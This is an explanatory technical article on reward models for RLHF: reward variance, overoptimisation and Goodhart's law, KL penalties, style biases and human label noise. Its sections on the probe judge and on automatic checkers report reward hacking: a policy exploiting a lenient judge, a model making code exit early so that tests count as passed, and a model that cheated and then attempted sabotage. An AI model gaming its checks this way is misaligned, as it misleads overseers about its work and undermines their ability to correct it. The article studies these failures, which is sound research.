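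The other result is that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to one good answer and the same low score to everything else, but they favor different answers. A policy that often writes the first answer and almost never the second will improve quickly with the reward model that favors the first, and hardly at all with the other. The ranking reverses for a policy that often writes the second answer and almost never the first. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score for all policies will miss this. The result fits the poor PPO runs with Llama-based reward models in the RewardBench 2 tests, though it does not show that low variance caused them.

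Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This may partly explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results.

### Testing the theory

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward and a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter language model as the starting policy. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The share of on-policy pairs ranged from 100% to 0%, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the differences between gold rewards while keeping their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that their variances could be compared.

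| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold reward. The correlation was −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from very few reward models, and the artificial squeezed gold reward helps make the correlations with accuracy negative. Razin and colleagues note that other sets of reward models can show a different relationship. The experiment is good evidence that a more accurate reward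 model can train a worse model, but not that this usually happens.

The choice between the reward models in the first and third rows of the table is closer to one a developer might face. On other models' answers, the reward model trained without on-policy pairs is 13 points more accurate than the one trained only on on-policy pairs. But it has half the reward variance and is less accurate on the policy's own answers. Reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to lower the gold reward in the end.

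For the first couple of passes, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, however, the gold reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell. The more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. Accuracy therefore matters more the longer training goes on, while variance matters most for a short run.

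High reward variance alone is not enough to train a better model. Razin and colleagues also trained several starting policies with four public reward models. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward most, but because of its errors, the gold reward did not rise to match. Which reward model produced the highest gold reward depended on the starting policy.

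### Standardised scores and a saturated judge

Rescaling the scores seems like an easy way to fix small gaps. GRPO in effect does this by subtracting the average score of a group of answers and then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Model A's scores in the example become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and model B's become 1.41, −0.82 and −0.59. The gold reward then rises about 22% faster under A than under B, so the more accurate model is now also the better one to train with.

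This works because model A's tiny gaps are exactly proportional to the real differences in quality. If a slight rewording of an answer could move its score by 0.01, the errors would be as large as the gaps, and standardising would magnify both equally. If all the answers in a group have the same score, there is no difference to magnify, so GRPO gets no signal about which one to prefer. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying the rewards by a constant did not change the trends. They suggest that when variance is low, sampling noise can dominate the estimated gradient, and scaling amplifies that noise.

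Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) may have found a case of this in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy on science questions using GRPO with groups of four answers, and the rewards came from a judge that checked each answer against a rubric. Most of their judges were "probes", small classifiers that take a frozen language model's internal activations as input. They trained the probes to reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o also graded the final policies. The table shows each judge's agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers, measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to satisfied and unsatisfied criteria.

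| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model writing its verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The policy scored 0.232 before training, and training with any of the judges raised its score. But the judge that did best on the fixed answers produced the worst of the trained policies, and the one that did worst produced the second best.

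Xie and colleagues then examined eight groups of answers from each of three runs, saved at the checkpoint they used for the comparison. The 8B probe's rewards averaged 1.000, with a standard deviation of 0.0005 within a group, and every answer in all eight groups scored above 0.95. The 1.7B probe's rewards had a standard deviation of 0.032, and only one of its eight groups had every answer above 0.95. Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8B probe's rewards varied too little for GRPO to learn from.

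That is plausible, but the samples come from late in training, when near-perfect scores could be a result of the failure rather than its cause. The 8B probe gave the policy almost full marks while GPT-4o gave it about half, so the policy seems to have learned to exploit the probe. One of its answers repeated the text that introduces an assistant's reply, and GPT-4o scored it 0. Spread alone does not explain the ranking either, because the 8B model that wrote out its verdicts had the widest spread (0.102) but did not produce the best policy. The study reports one run per judge and tested each policy on 100 prompts. The 95% confidence intervals for the 1.7B and 8B probes, 0.573 to 0.708 and 0.432 to 0.575, barely overlap, but they do not account for variation between training runs.

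### Low average error, high regret

When training moves a policy far from its starting point, rare errors become a greater danger than small gaps. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a reward model can have low average error on its training distribution and still lead to high regret. Regret is the gold reward lost by using the policy the reward model favours instead of the best possible one.

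Suppose a starting policy writes good answers, worth 0.9, and poor answers, worth 0.1, about equally often. Once in 10,000 answers it writes empty praise for the user, which is worth 0. The reward model scores everything correctly except the praise, which it scores at 1. Its average error is 0.0001, and it misranks only about one in 5,000 random pairs of answers. Yet the policy that maximises the reward model's score writes only praise. The average gold reward falls from 0.5 to 0, whereas writing only good answers would have raised it to 0.9.

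The proof generalises this. Average error weights each answer by its frequency in the data, so an answer that makes up a share p of the data can have an error of ε/p and add only ε to the average. One can therefore build a counterexample by taking a bad policy whose answers are rare in the data and raising their scores until the policy looks best, which hardly changes the average error. Language has many such answers, because any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of what a model could write.

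The guarantee returns if the trained policy stays close enough to the data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that

|average proxy reward − average gold reward| ≤ √(1 + χ²) × RMS error

The root-mean-square (RMS) error is the reward model's typical error on its training distribution. The χ² divergence measures how far the trained policy's prompts and answers have moved from that distribution, and it grows rapidly when the policy often writes answers that are rare in the data. In the example, the RMS error is 0.01 and the multiplier for a policy that writes only praise is 100. The bound is therefore 1, which equals the gap between the proxy reward of 1 and the gold reward of 0. For a policy that writes praise 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, the multiplier is 1.4 and the gap is at most 0.014.

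Developers cannot check this bound directly, because the RMS error is measured against true values, which pairwise labels do not provide. A low Bradley-Terry loss is only indirect evidence that the error is small. The multiplier also grows if deployment prompts differ from those in the preference data, even when the policy has barely changed.

A KL penalty can keep the multiplier small only if it is strong enough. In the example, the ideal policy with β = 0.05 writes praise for about 0.15% of prompts, and its gold reward is close to 0.9. With β = 0.01, it writes praise for more than 80% of prompts, and its gold reward is about 0.17. Best-of-16 applies little optimization pressure and would return praise for only about 0.16% of prompts.

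Several theoretical papers rely on weaker conditions. The strictest condition, global coverage, requires the data to cover everything any policy might do. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) instead uses local coverage, which concerns only policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting one. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a guarantee with no coverage assumption for a method that keeps collecting feedback as the policy changes. This supports the common practice of gathering fresh labels on the policy's new answers, though the extra labels add to the cost.

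Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider a proxy whose scores correlate with the gold reward on the starting policy's behaviour. They prove that maximising the proxy minus a penalty based on χ² divergence gives a lower bound on the improvement in gold reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's weight as the standard deviation of the proxy scores times √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. Since √(1 − r²) is 0.44 when r = 0.9 and 0.87 when r = 0.5, a better proxy needs a smaller weight. In four realistic settings, including RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues found that this penalty prevented exploitation of the proxy better than the usual KL penalty. But developers must know r to set the weight, and they need gold scores to estimate it.

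The usual KL penalty can fail when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward despite the penalty, with no more gold reward than the starting policy. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty works much better, but they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed ones.

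### Distances between reward functions

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) for comparing a learned reward function with the gold reward directly, without training a policy. One reason to avoid relying on a trained policy is that it may hide errors in the learned reward. If people prefer A to B to C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the policy will choose A and appear flawless until A is unavailable, when it will choose C over B.

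EPIC first removes differences that never change which policy is best. In RLHF, where each prompt gets a single answer, this means subtracting each prompt's average score. It then calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two sets of scores over a chosen range of cases, and the distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for identical preferences and 1 for opposite ones. For the three answers in the first example, suppose a third reward model gives scores of 1, 0.9 and 0. It is 100% accurate, but its distance from the gold reward is 0.21. The distance reflects a real fault, because this model ranks some policies wrongly. It gives an average score of 0.9 to a policy that always writes the middling answer, and 0.8 to one that writes the best answer 80% of the time and the worst answer 20% of the time. The gold reward gives them 0.5 and 0.8, so it ranks the second policy higher. Accuracy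 depends only on the order of single answers, but a policy produces a mixture of answers, so its average score also depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret if the chosen cases cover what the resulting policies do. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances, called Standardised Reward Comparison, with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and it sets both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret. In small random environments with 32 states and four actions, one STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

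Researchers rarely use these distances for language models, mainly because computing them requires numerical gold rewards and people usually supply only comparisons. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward function is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest training a stand-in on a large set of human data, but any errors in the stand-in would affect the measurement. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) could apply EPIC to rewards from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, because the true reward in each task was whether the agent had reached a known goal.

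Coverage is a problem here too. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Covering them all evenly would make EPIC's regret limit useless, because its constant can grow with the number of states and actions. Covering only plausible answers would leave out the strange ones a policy might discover. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* makes the related criticism that EPIC uses reward values for transitions that may be impossible in the environment. Even in a simpler setting, a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent reward functions whose true distance was 0, although the estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly.

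Even an exact distance from the gold reward would not show which reward model trains a policy fastest. Model A's scores are a rescaled copy of the gold reward, so its EPIC distance is 0, while model B's is 0.30. EPIC and STARC deliberately ignore scale, which affects how quickly ordinary policy-gradient training finds the best policy, though not which policy is best.

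## What happens when a policy is optimised against a reward model?

At first the proxy reward and the gold reward usually rise together. If training continues, the proxy reward keeps climbing while the gold reward levels off and often falls. By then the policy produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and training has favoured answers that the reward model overrates. How soon this happens depends on the reward model's size and training data, the optimiser, and the kind of errors the reward model makes.

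### Selecting for errors

Every reward model scores some answers too high and others too low. Over a random sample of answers, these errors can mostly cancel out. But training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

Distribution shift makes this selection worse. As the policy changes, it writes answers that are rarer in the reward model's training data, where errors tend to be larger. Training then favours more overrated answers, which moves the policy further from the data. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length even beyond the point where more words stop helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

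This is a case of Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form, in which the proxy is the true value plus independent noise. If the true value and the noise are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected true value is half the proxy score, so an answer that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. Picking the best of 100 answers by this proxy gives an average proxy score of about 3.5 and an average true value of about 1.8. Picking by true value would give an average of about 2.5.

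The proxy overstates the gain here, but more optimisation never does harm, since a proxy score of 6 still implies an expected true value of 3. This kind of error therefore cannot explain a falling gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the relation between proxy and gold changes once answers become unusual, as in the length example. They also discuss causal Goodhart, in which two things occur together but neither produces the other. For instance, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not extend to stronger ones.

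### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation before 2022 but had not measured it carefully. With their simulated gold reward model, Gao and colleagues could do so. They optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against proxies of different sizes, with best-of-N and with PPO, and tracked the gold score throughout. They set the starting policy's average score at 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. Two curves fitted the results:

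best-of-N: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. In the PPO runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d was roughly proportional to the number of steps. α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) Both depend on the reward model and the optimiser.

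With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward under best-of-N is d − 0.25d². It peaks at d = 2 with a gain of 1, or one standard deviation of the gold score. The KL divergence there is 4, which best-of-N reaches at about N = 147. At d = 4 the gain has fallen to zero, so the chosen answers are on average no better than a random one. Reaching that point would take about 24 million answers per prompt, so the compute needed for sampling keeps best-of-N from the worst of the decline.

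Reinforcement learning has no such protection. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, its curve peaks at d = 2.7, a KL of 7.4, and the gain disappears at d = 7.4, a KL of 55, which a long training run can reach. PPO used far more KL than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, so KL is not a fair way to compare how hard the two methods have optimised. The methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although PPO reached a higher peak in gold reward.

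Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The PPO formula is less certain because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, which cannot be right.

Larger proxies delayed and softened the decline. For PPO, the same α could be used for every proxy size, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

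*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found overoptimisation in DPO and similar methods. The reinforcement learning curve also fits these results, with win rates in place of the gold reward, and its error was half that of a simple quadratic curve.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simplified model in which the quality of possible answers has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a reward model learns from M comparisons, and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K, then

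gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Two limits apply, and the smaller one binds. With little optimisation, the gain can grow with the square root of K, which matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K passes the logarithm of the data, moving further cannot raise the ceiling, and in practice it risks overoptimisation.

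Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the ceiling slowly. With σ = 1 and p = 1, the ceiling is about 3.9 for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million. A thousand times as much labelling therefore raises it by 38% and roughly doubles the KL divergence that the data can support.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N could reach. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms cannot be distinguished for that proxy. They can be for the 4-billion-parameter proxy, though the difference is small. The pattern also held when noise flipped a third of the labels. However, the researchers only selected or reweighted answers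 from a fixed model and did not train any policies, so the formula has not yet been tested on the larger shifts that PPO produces.

### Larger judges and judges that reason

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, extended this work to generative judges. Their task was creative writing, where no program can check the result. For the gold judge, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes, and it was right 79% of the time on new pairs. They used it to label data for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then used those judges to train policies with online DPO, which compares fresh answers from the current policy. Some judges gave only a verdict and others reasoned first.

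The team rated successive versions of each policy with Elo scores, a scale from chess on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained a policy of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are separate, so only the changes can be compared. The later version should beat the earlier one about 72% of the time based on the ratings from the policy's own judge, but about 15% of the time based on the gold ratings. Individual readings are noisy (the gold rating was 577 ten steps before the end), but the fall is much larger than this variation.

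Reasoning made judges of every size more accurate but usually worse for training policies. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the judge that gave only verdicts produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating, and the average advantage across all eight was 126 points. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained by verdict-only judges. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3% between two checkpoints, but the earlier checkpoint produced the better policy.

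The experiments do not show that reasoning itself caused the worse results. The team also trained the two kinds of judge differently, fine-tuning one on correct verdicts and using GRPO for the other. The gold judge gave only verdicts too, and may share preferences with the smaller verdict-only judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the one from the verdict-only side 42 times, or about half the time. Stories with high gold ratings could also have obvious faults. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a verdict-only judge's best policy began with the same line.

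The evidence that larger judges help is more consistent. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, moving from a 4-billion to a 14-billion verdict-only judge raised the peak gold rating from 1488 to 1719, so a judge larger than the policy can help. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion model did slightly better than the 14-billion one. The gold rating can also peak sooner with a larger policy. With a 4-billion reasoning judge, it peaked at about step 130 for an 8-billion policy and about step 320 for a 4-billion policy. Gao and colleagues found no such effect, but they tested only two policy sizes and measured KL instead of training steps.

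### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty helps only if a policy must diverge far from the starting policy to reach large errors. With the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied, it can reach them with almost no KL divergence. Suppose a policy raises the share of its answers that are of a certain kind from q to p. If both shares are small, the KL divergence is roughly p × log(p/q). Errors alone can raise the average proxy reward by 10 if 1% of answers are overrated by 1,000, or if 0.001% are overrated by a million. The table gives the KL divergence in each case under two assumptions about how rare such errors were in the starting policy.

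| How the proxy reward rises by 10 | Heavy tail: errors above t have probability 1/t³ | Light tail: errors above t have probability e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of 1,000 on 1% of answers | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Errors of 1,000,000 on 0.001% of answers | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can exploit larger errors more rarely, so the KL divergence, and with it the penalty, shrinks towards zero. The gold reward may not improve at all, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are light-tailed, extreme errors are so improbable that the divergence stays near 10.

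Existing reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues searched for token strings that would get very high scores from Starling 7B, an open reward model. A policy that wrote the best string they found 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so it may have missed more exploitable ones. A reward with an upper limit would avoid catastrophic Goodhart, but clipping scores can discard information when the true stakes include extreme values, as in share trading.

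Light-tailed errors alone do not guarantee that optimisation improves quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and also independent of quality, weakening the penalty can raise the gold reward without limit. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, so errors in practice probably depend on quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the proxy scores every answer perfectly except those within one standard deviation of average quality, to which it adds a random error with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of quality. Yet about 97% of the answers that score above 3 are from this middle group and have large positive errors. Raising the cutoff from 1.5 to 3 halves the mean quality of the selected answers, from about 0.70 to about 0.34.

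In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold reward at any given KL. They caution that this may depend on their settings. A strong penalty can also prevent much of the improvement. When Raychev and colleagues varied β, the weight that keeps online DPO close to its starting policy, the peak gold rating was 1122 at the weakest setting, 0.002, and 357 at the strongest, 0.1. So developers cannot simply choose a strong penalty to be safe. Ensembles of reward models and new labels collected during training address the reward model's errors, which a KL penalty leaves in place.

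### Length, format and style

The easiest errors to exploit are often stylistic, because a policy can add headings or extra paragraphs to almost any answer. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe a reward model that scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. A policy trained on those scores would learn to write longer answers but almost nothing about physics.

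RM-Bench measures this weakness across chat, code, mathematics and safety. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so the reward model cannot pick the right one just by recognising the stronger writer. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. The right answer has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong answer in normal ones, and the less elaborate style in hard ones.

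The reward model with the highest average in 2024, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 28.4% on hard mathematics and 30.7% on hard code. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports much better results for its successors. But *Patterning in Practice* reports that a reward model trained in 2026 on the older Skywork data had nearly the same weakness.

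| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 2, 9B, on older Skywork data (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The easy scores differ by only ten points and the hard ones by more than fifty, so a benchmark that doesn't control for style could miss most of the difference. Size, data and starting model all seem to matter. A high hard score can mislead if the easy score is low. One model in the 2024 test scored 69.4 on hard comparisons and 57.5 on easy ones, which suggests that it favoured plain answers. A policy could exploit that preference by leaving things out.

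Liu and colleagues found some evidence that RM-Bench scores predict how trained policies behave. Among four reward models, those with higher hard accuracy in chat tended to produce policies that relied less on style. Across several tasks, RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 with policy results, but four reward models are too few to establish this firmly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, correcting for length during training changed the balance between KL and win rate, but overoptimisation remained and may have got worse.

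Smaller changes in form can also make reward models rank answers wrongly. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench questions in 28 ways that should not affect how the answers are ranked, such as paraphrasing text, adding typos, putting quotation marks around prompts and answers, and renaming variables in code. Leading reward models lost accuracy across these changes and did worse than chance under some of them.

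RewardBench's mathematics questions are flawed because every right answer has its result in a box and every wrong answer has it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so part of its original score had come from recognising the format. A policy trained against that model could earn the same reward by putting a wrong result in a box.

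Wu and colleagues partly fixed this brittleness by training a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, altering the questions reduced this model's accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 16.6 for the standard model. Its accuracy was higher on the altered questions (57.7% against 54.1%) but lower on the originals (66.4% against 70.6%). A developer who looked only at the original questions would therefore reject the more robust model, yet answers obtained with it won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with the standard one.

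### Searching for disagreement

Tests like these target weaknesses that their designers already suspect. Another approach is to search a large pool of answers for cases on which reward models disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, did this with ten reward models. They took 1,000 prompts, rewrote them to make memorised answers less useful, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. For every two reward models, they picked the ten pairs of answers whose score gaps differed most between the two models. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the resulting 450 pairs.

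The best reward model, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, agreed with Claude on 91.6% of its disputed pairs. The Llama-based Skywork V2 model, which scores 86.5 on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, came last with 24.9%. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of persistent biases in reward models, names the Llama-based model as the leader on RewardBench 2.

The 24.9% agreement rate does not show how often the model is wrong in ordinary use, because the method chooses pairs on which two reward models tend to favour different answers. When one agrees with Claude, the other usually does not, so the ten agreement rates average 50%. The choice of pairs also depends on scaling. The team used each reward model's highest and lowest scores as the ends of its scale, so a single extreme score shrinks the gaps between that model's other scores. The selected pairs will then mostly be ones that the opposing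 model scores far apart. Claude was also the only judge of which reward model was right. The competition is most useful for finding disputed answers that people can examine before a policy starts producing them in training.

### Automatic checkers

Programs that check mathematics and code have no learned bias toward long answers. Their reward is usually 0 or 1, which rules out the extreme scores that cause catastrophic Goodhart. But the checker is still a proxy, and a policy can learn to pass it in ways the checker's designers did not intend. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model being trained on programming tasks had learned to make its code exit before all the tests had run, which the system counted as success.

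Such cheating can also affect behaviour outside the task. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks then behaved worse in unrelated tests, including by attempting sabotage. They had given the model documents describing the cheats, so the experiment is better evidence of the effects of cheating than of how often models discover it unaided. A loophole in a checker is easier to repair than a bias in a reward model, because a developer can reproduce it and change the code. But someone has to notice it first, and the reward curve doesn't help because a successful cheat earns the same reward as a correct solution.

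## How far can human preferences serve as ground truth?

When no program can check an answer, developers treat people's stated preferences as ground truth, both to train a reward model and to measure its accuracy. These labels can mislead for three reasons. A person may choose hastily or have no firm preference, which produces random noise. Two people may want different things, in which case neither label is a mistake. Or most people may make the same mistake, such as believing a confident falsehood. Collecting more labels averages out random noise, but it does not settle a disagreement, and it makes a shared error look better established.

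In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert traces the use of a single score to a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. Under the theorem, a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they meet a few conditions. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert argues that preference data meet essentially none of the conditions. People's preferences change while they label, depend on how the interface frames the choice, and can be circular when the answers are complex.

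### How often people agree

The labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time in 2022, and recent figures are similar. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed 57.8% of the time. Two people guessing would agree 50% of the time, so researchers often rescale agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On that scale, agreement between two experts was (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.43. The experts agreed more about law (0.50) than about the arts (0.35). *TaP* (2025) reports higher agreement, close to 80% on 300 samples, and compares it with a range of 60% to 75%.

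People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from about 57% to 79%. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change. Even so, part of the disagreement between people must be noise, because the same person can judge the same comparison differently on different days.

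Many disagreements between labellers are about whether either answer is better at all. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers, and excluded one person who agreed too little with the rest. Among the other five, 63% of disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who preferred one answer. When labellers can't call a tie, their choice between two close answers is almost random. Anthropic's early labelling scale, which Lambert describes, had eight points and no option for a tie.

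### What noise does to a measurement

Suppose a share f of the test labels is flipped at random. A reward model with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

A reward model gets credit when it is right and the label is intact, and also when it is wrong and the label is flipped. If a fraction f = 0.25 of the labels are flipped, a perfect reward model scores 75%. Models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 70% and 65%, so the noise halves the gap between them.

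A smaller gap takes more data to detect. If each model has its own set of test comparisons, the number each needs for a difference to reach the usual 95% level is

n = 1.96² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the measured accuracies. With clean labels, this is 3.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 96. With a quarter of the labels flipped, it is 3.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 670. Even then the test would detect the difference only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 196 clean comparisons per model, or 1,370 noisy ones.

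Testing both models on the same comparisons helps, because a flipped label then affects both. If the models make errors independently, about 400 noisy comparisons are enough instead of 670. That is still more than some domains of RewardBench 2 contain, which is a good reason to keep a benchmark's labels clean.

Noise also makes it easy to misjudge how much a reward model could still improve. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper bound for its own model, which scored 65.7%. But agreement between two experts understates what a perfect model could achieve, because both experts make errors. Two experts who each mislabel a random 17% of pairs would agree on about 72% of them, while a perfect model would match either expert on 83%. The limit is also higher than the agreement rate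 if the experts have different preferences, because a model that always sides with the majority matches a random expert more often than a second random expert would.

Random noise is still the mildest of the three problems, because it leaves the better reward model ahead on average. It also does little harm to the ranking of answers that a reward model learns. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if random errors of judgement follow the same distribution for every answer, a reward model trained on enough comparisons ranks answers by their average value. However, noise does shrink the gaps between scores. If 95% of people prefer A to B and a quarter of the labels are flipped, the data show 72.5% preferring A, and the Bradley-Terry gap falls from 2.9 to 1.0. With the same KL penalty, training then pushes the model less strongly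 towards A.

Collecting several labels per comparison also reduces noise. If five people label each comparison and each errs 25% of the time, their majority errs only about 10% of the time. For comparing two reward models, though, new comparisons use labels more efficiently than repeated ones. With three labels per comparison, the two models above need about 310 comparisons each, but that takes 930 labels instead of 670.

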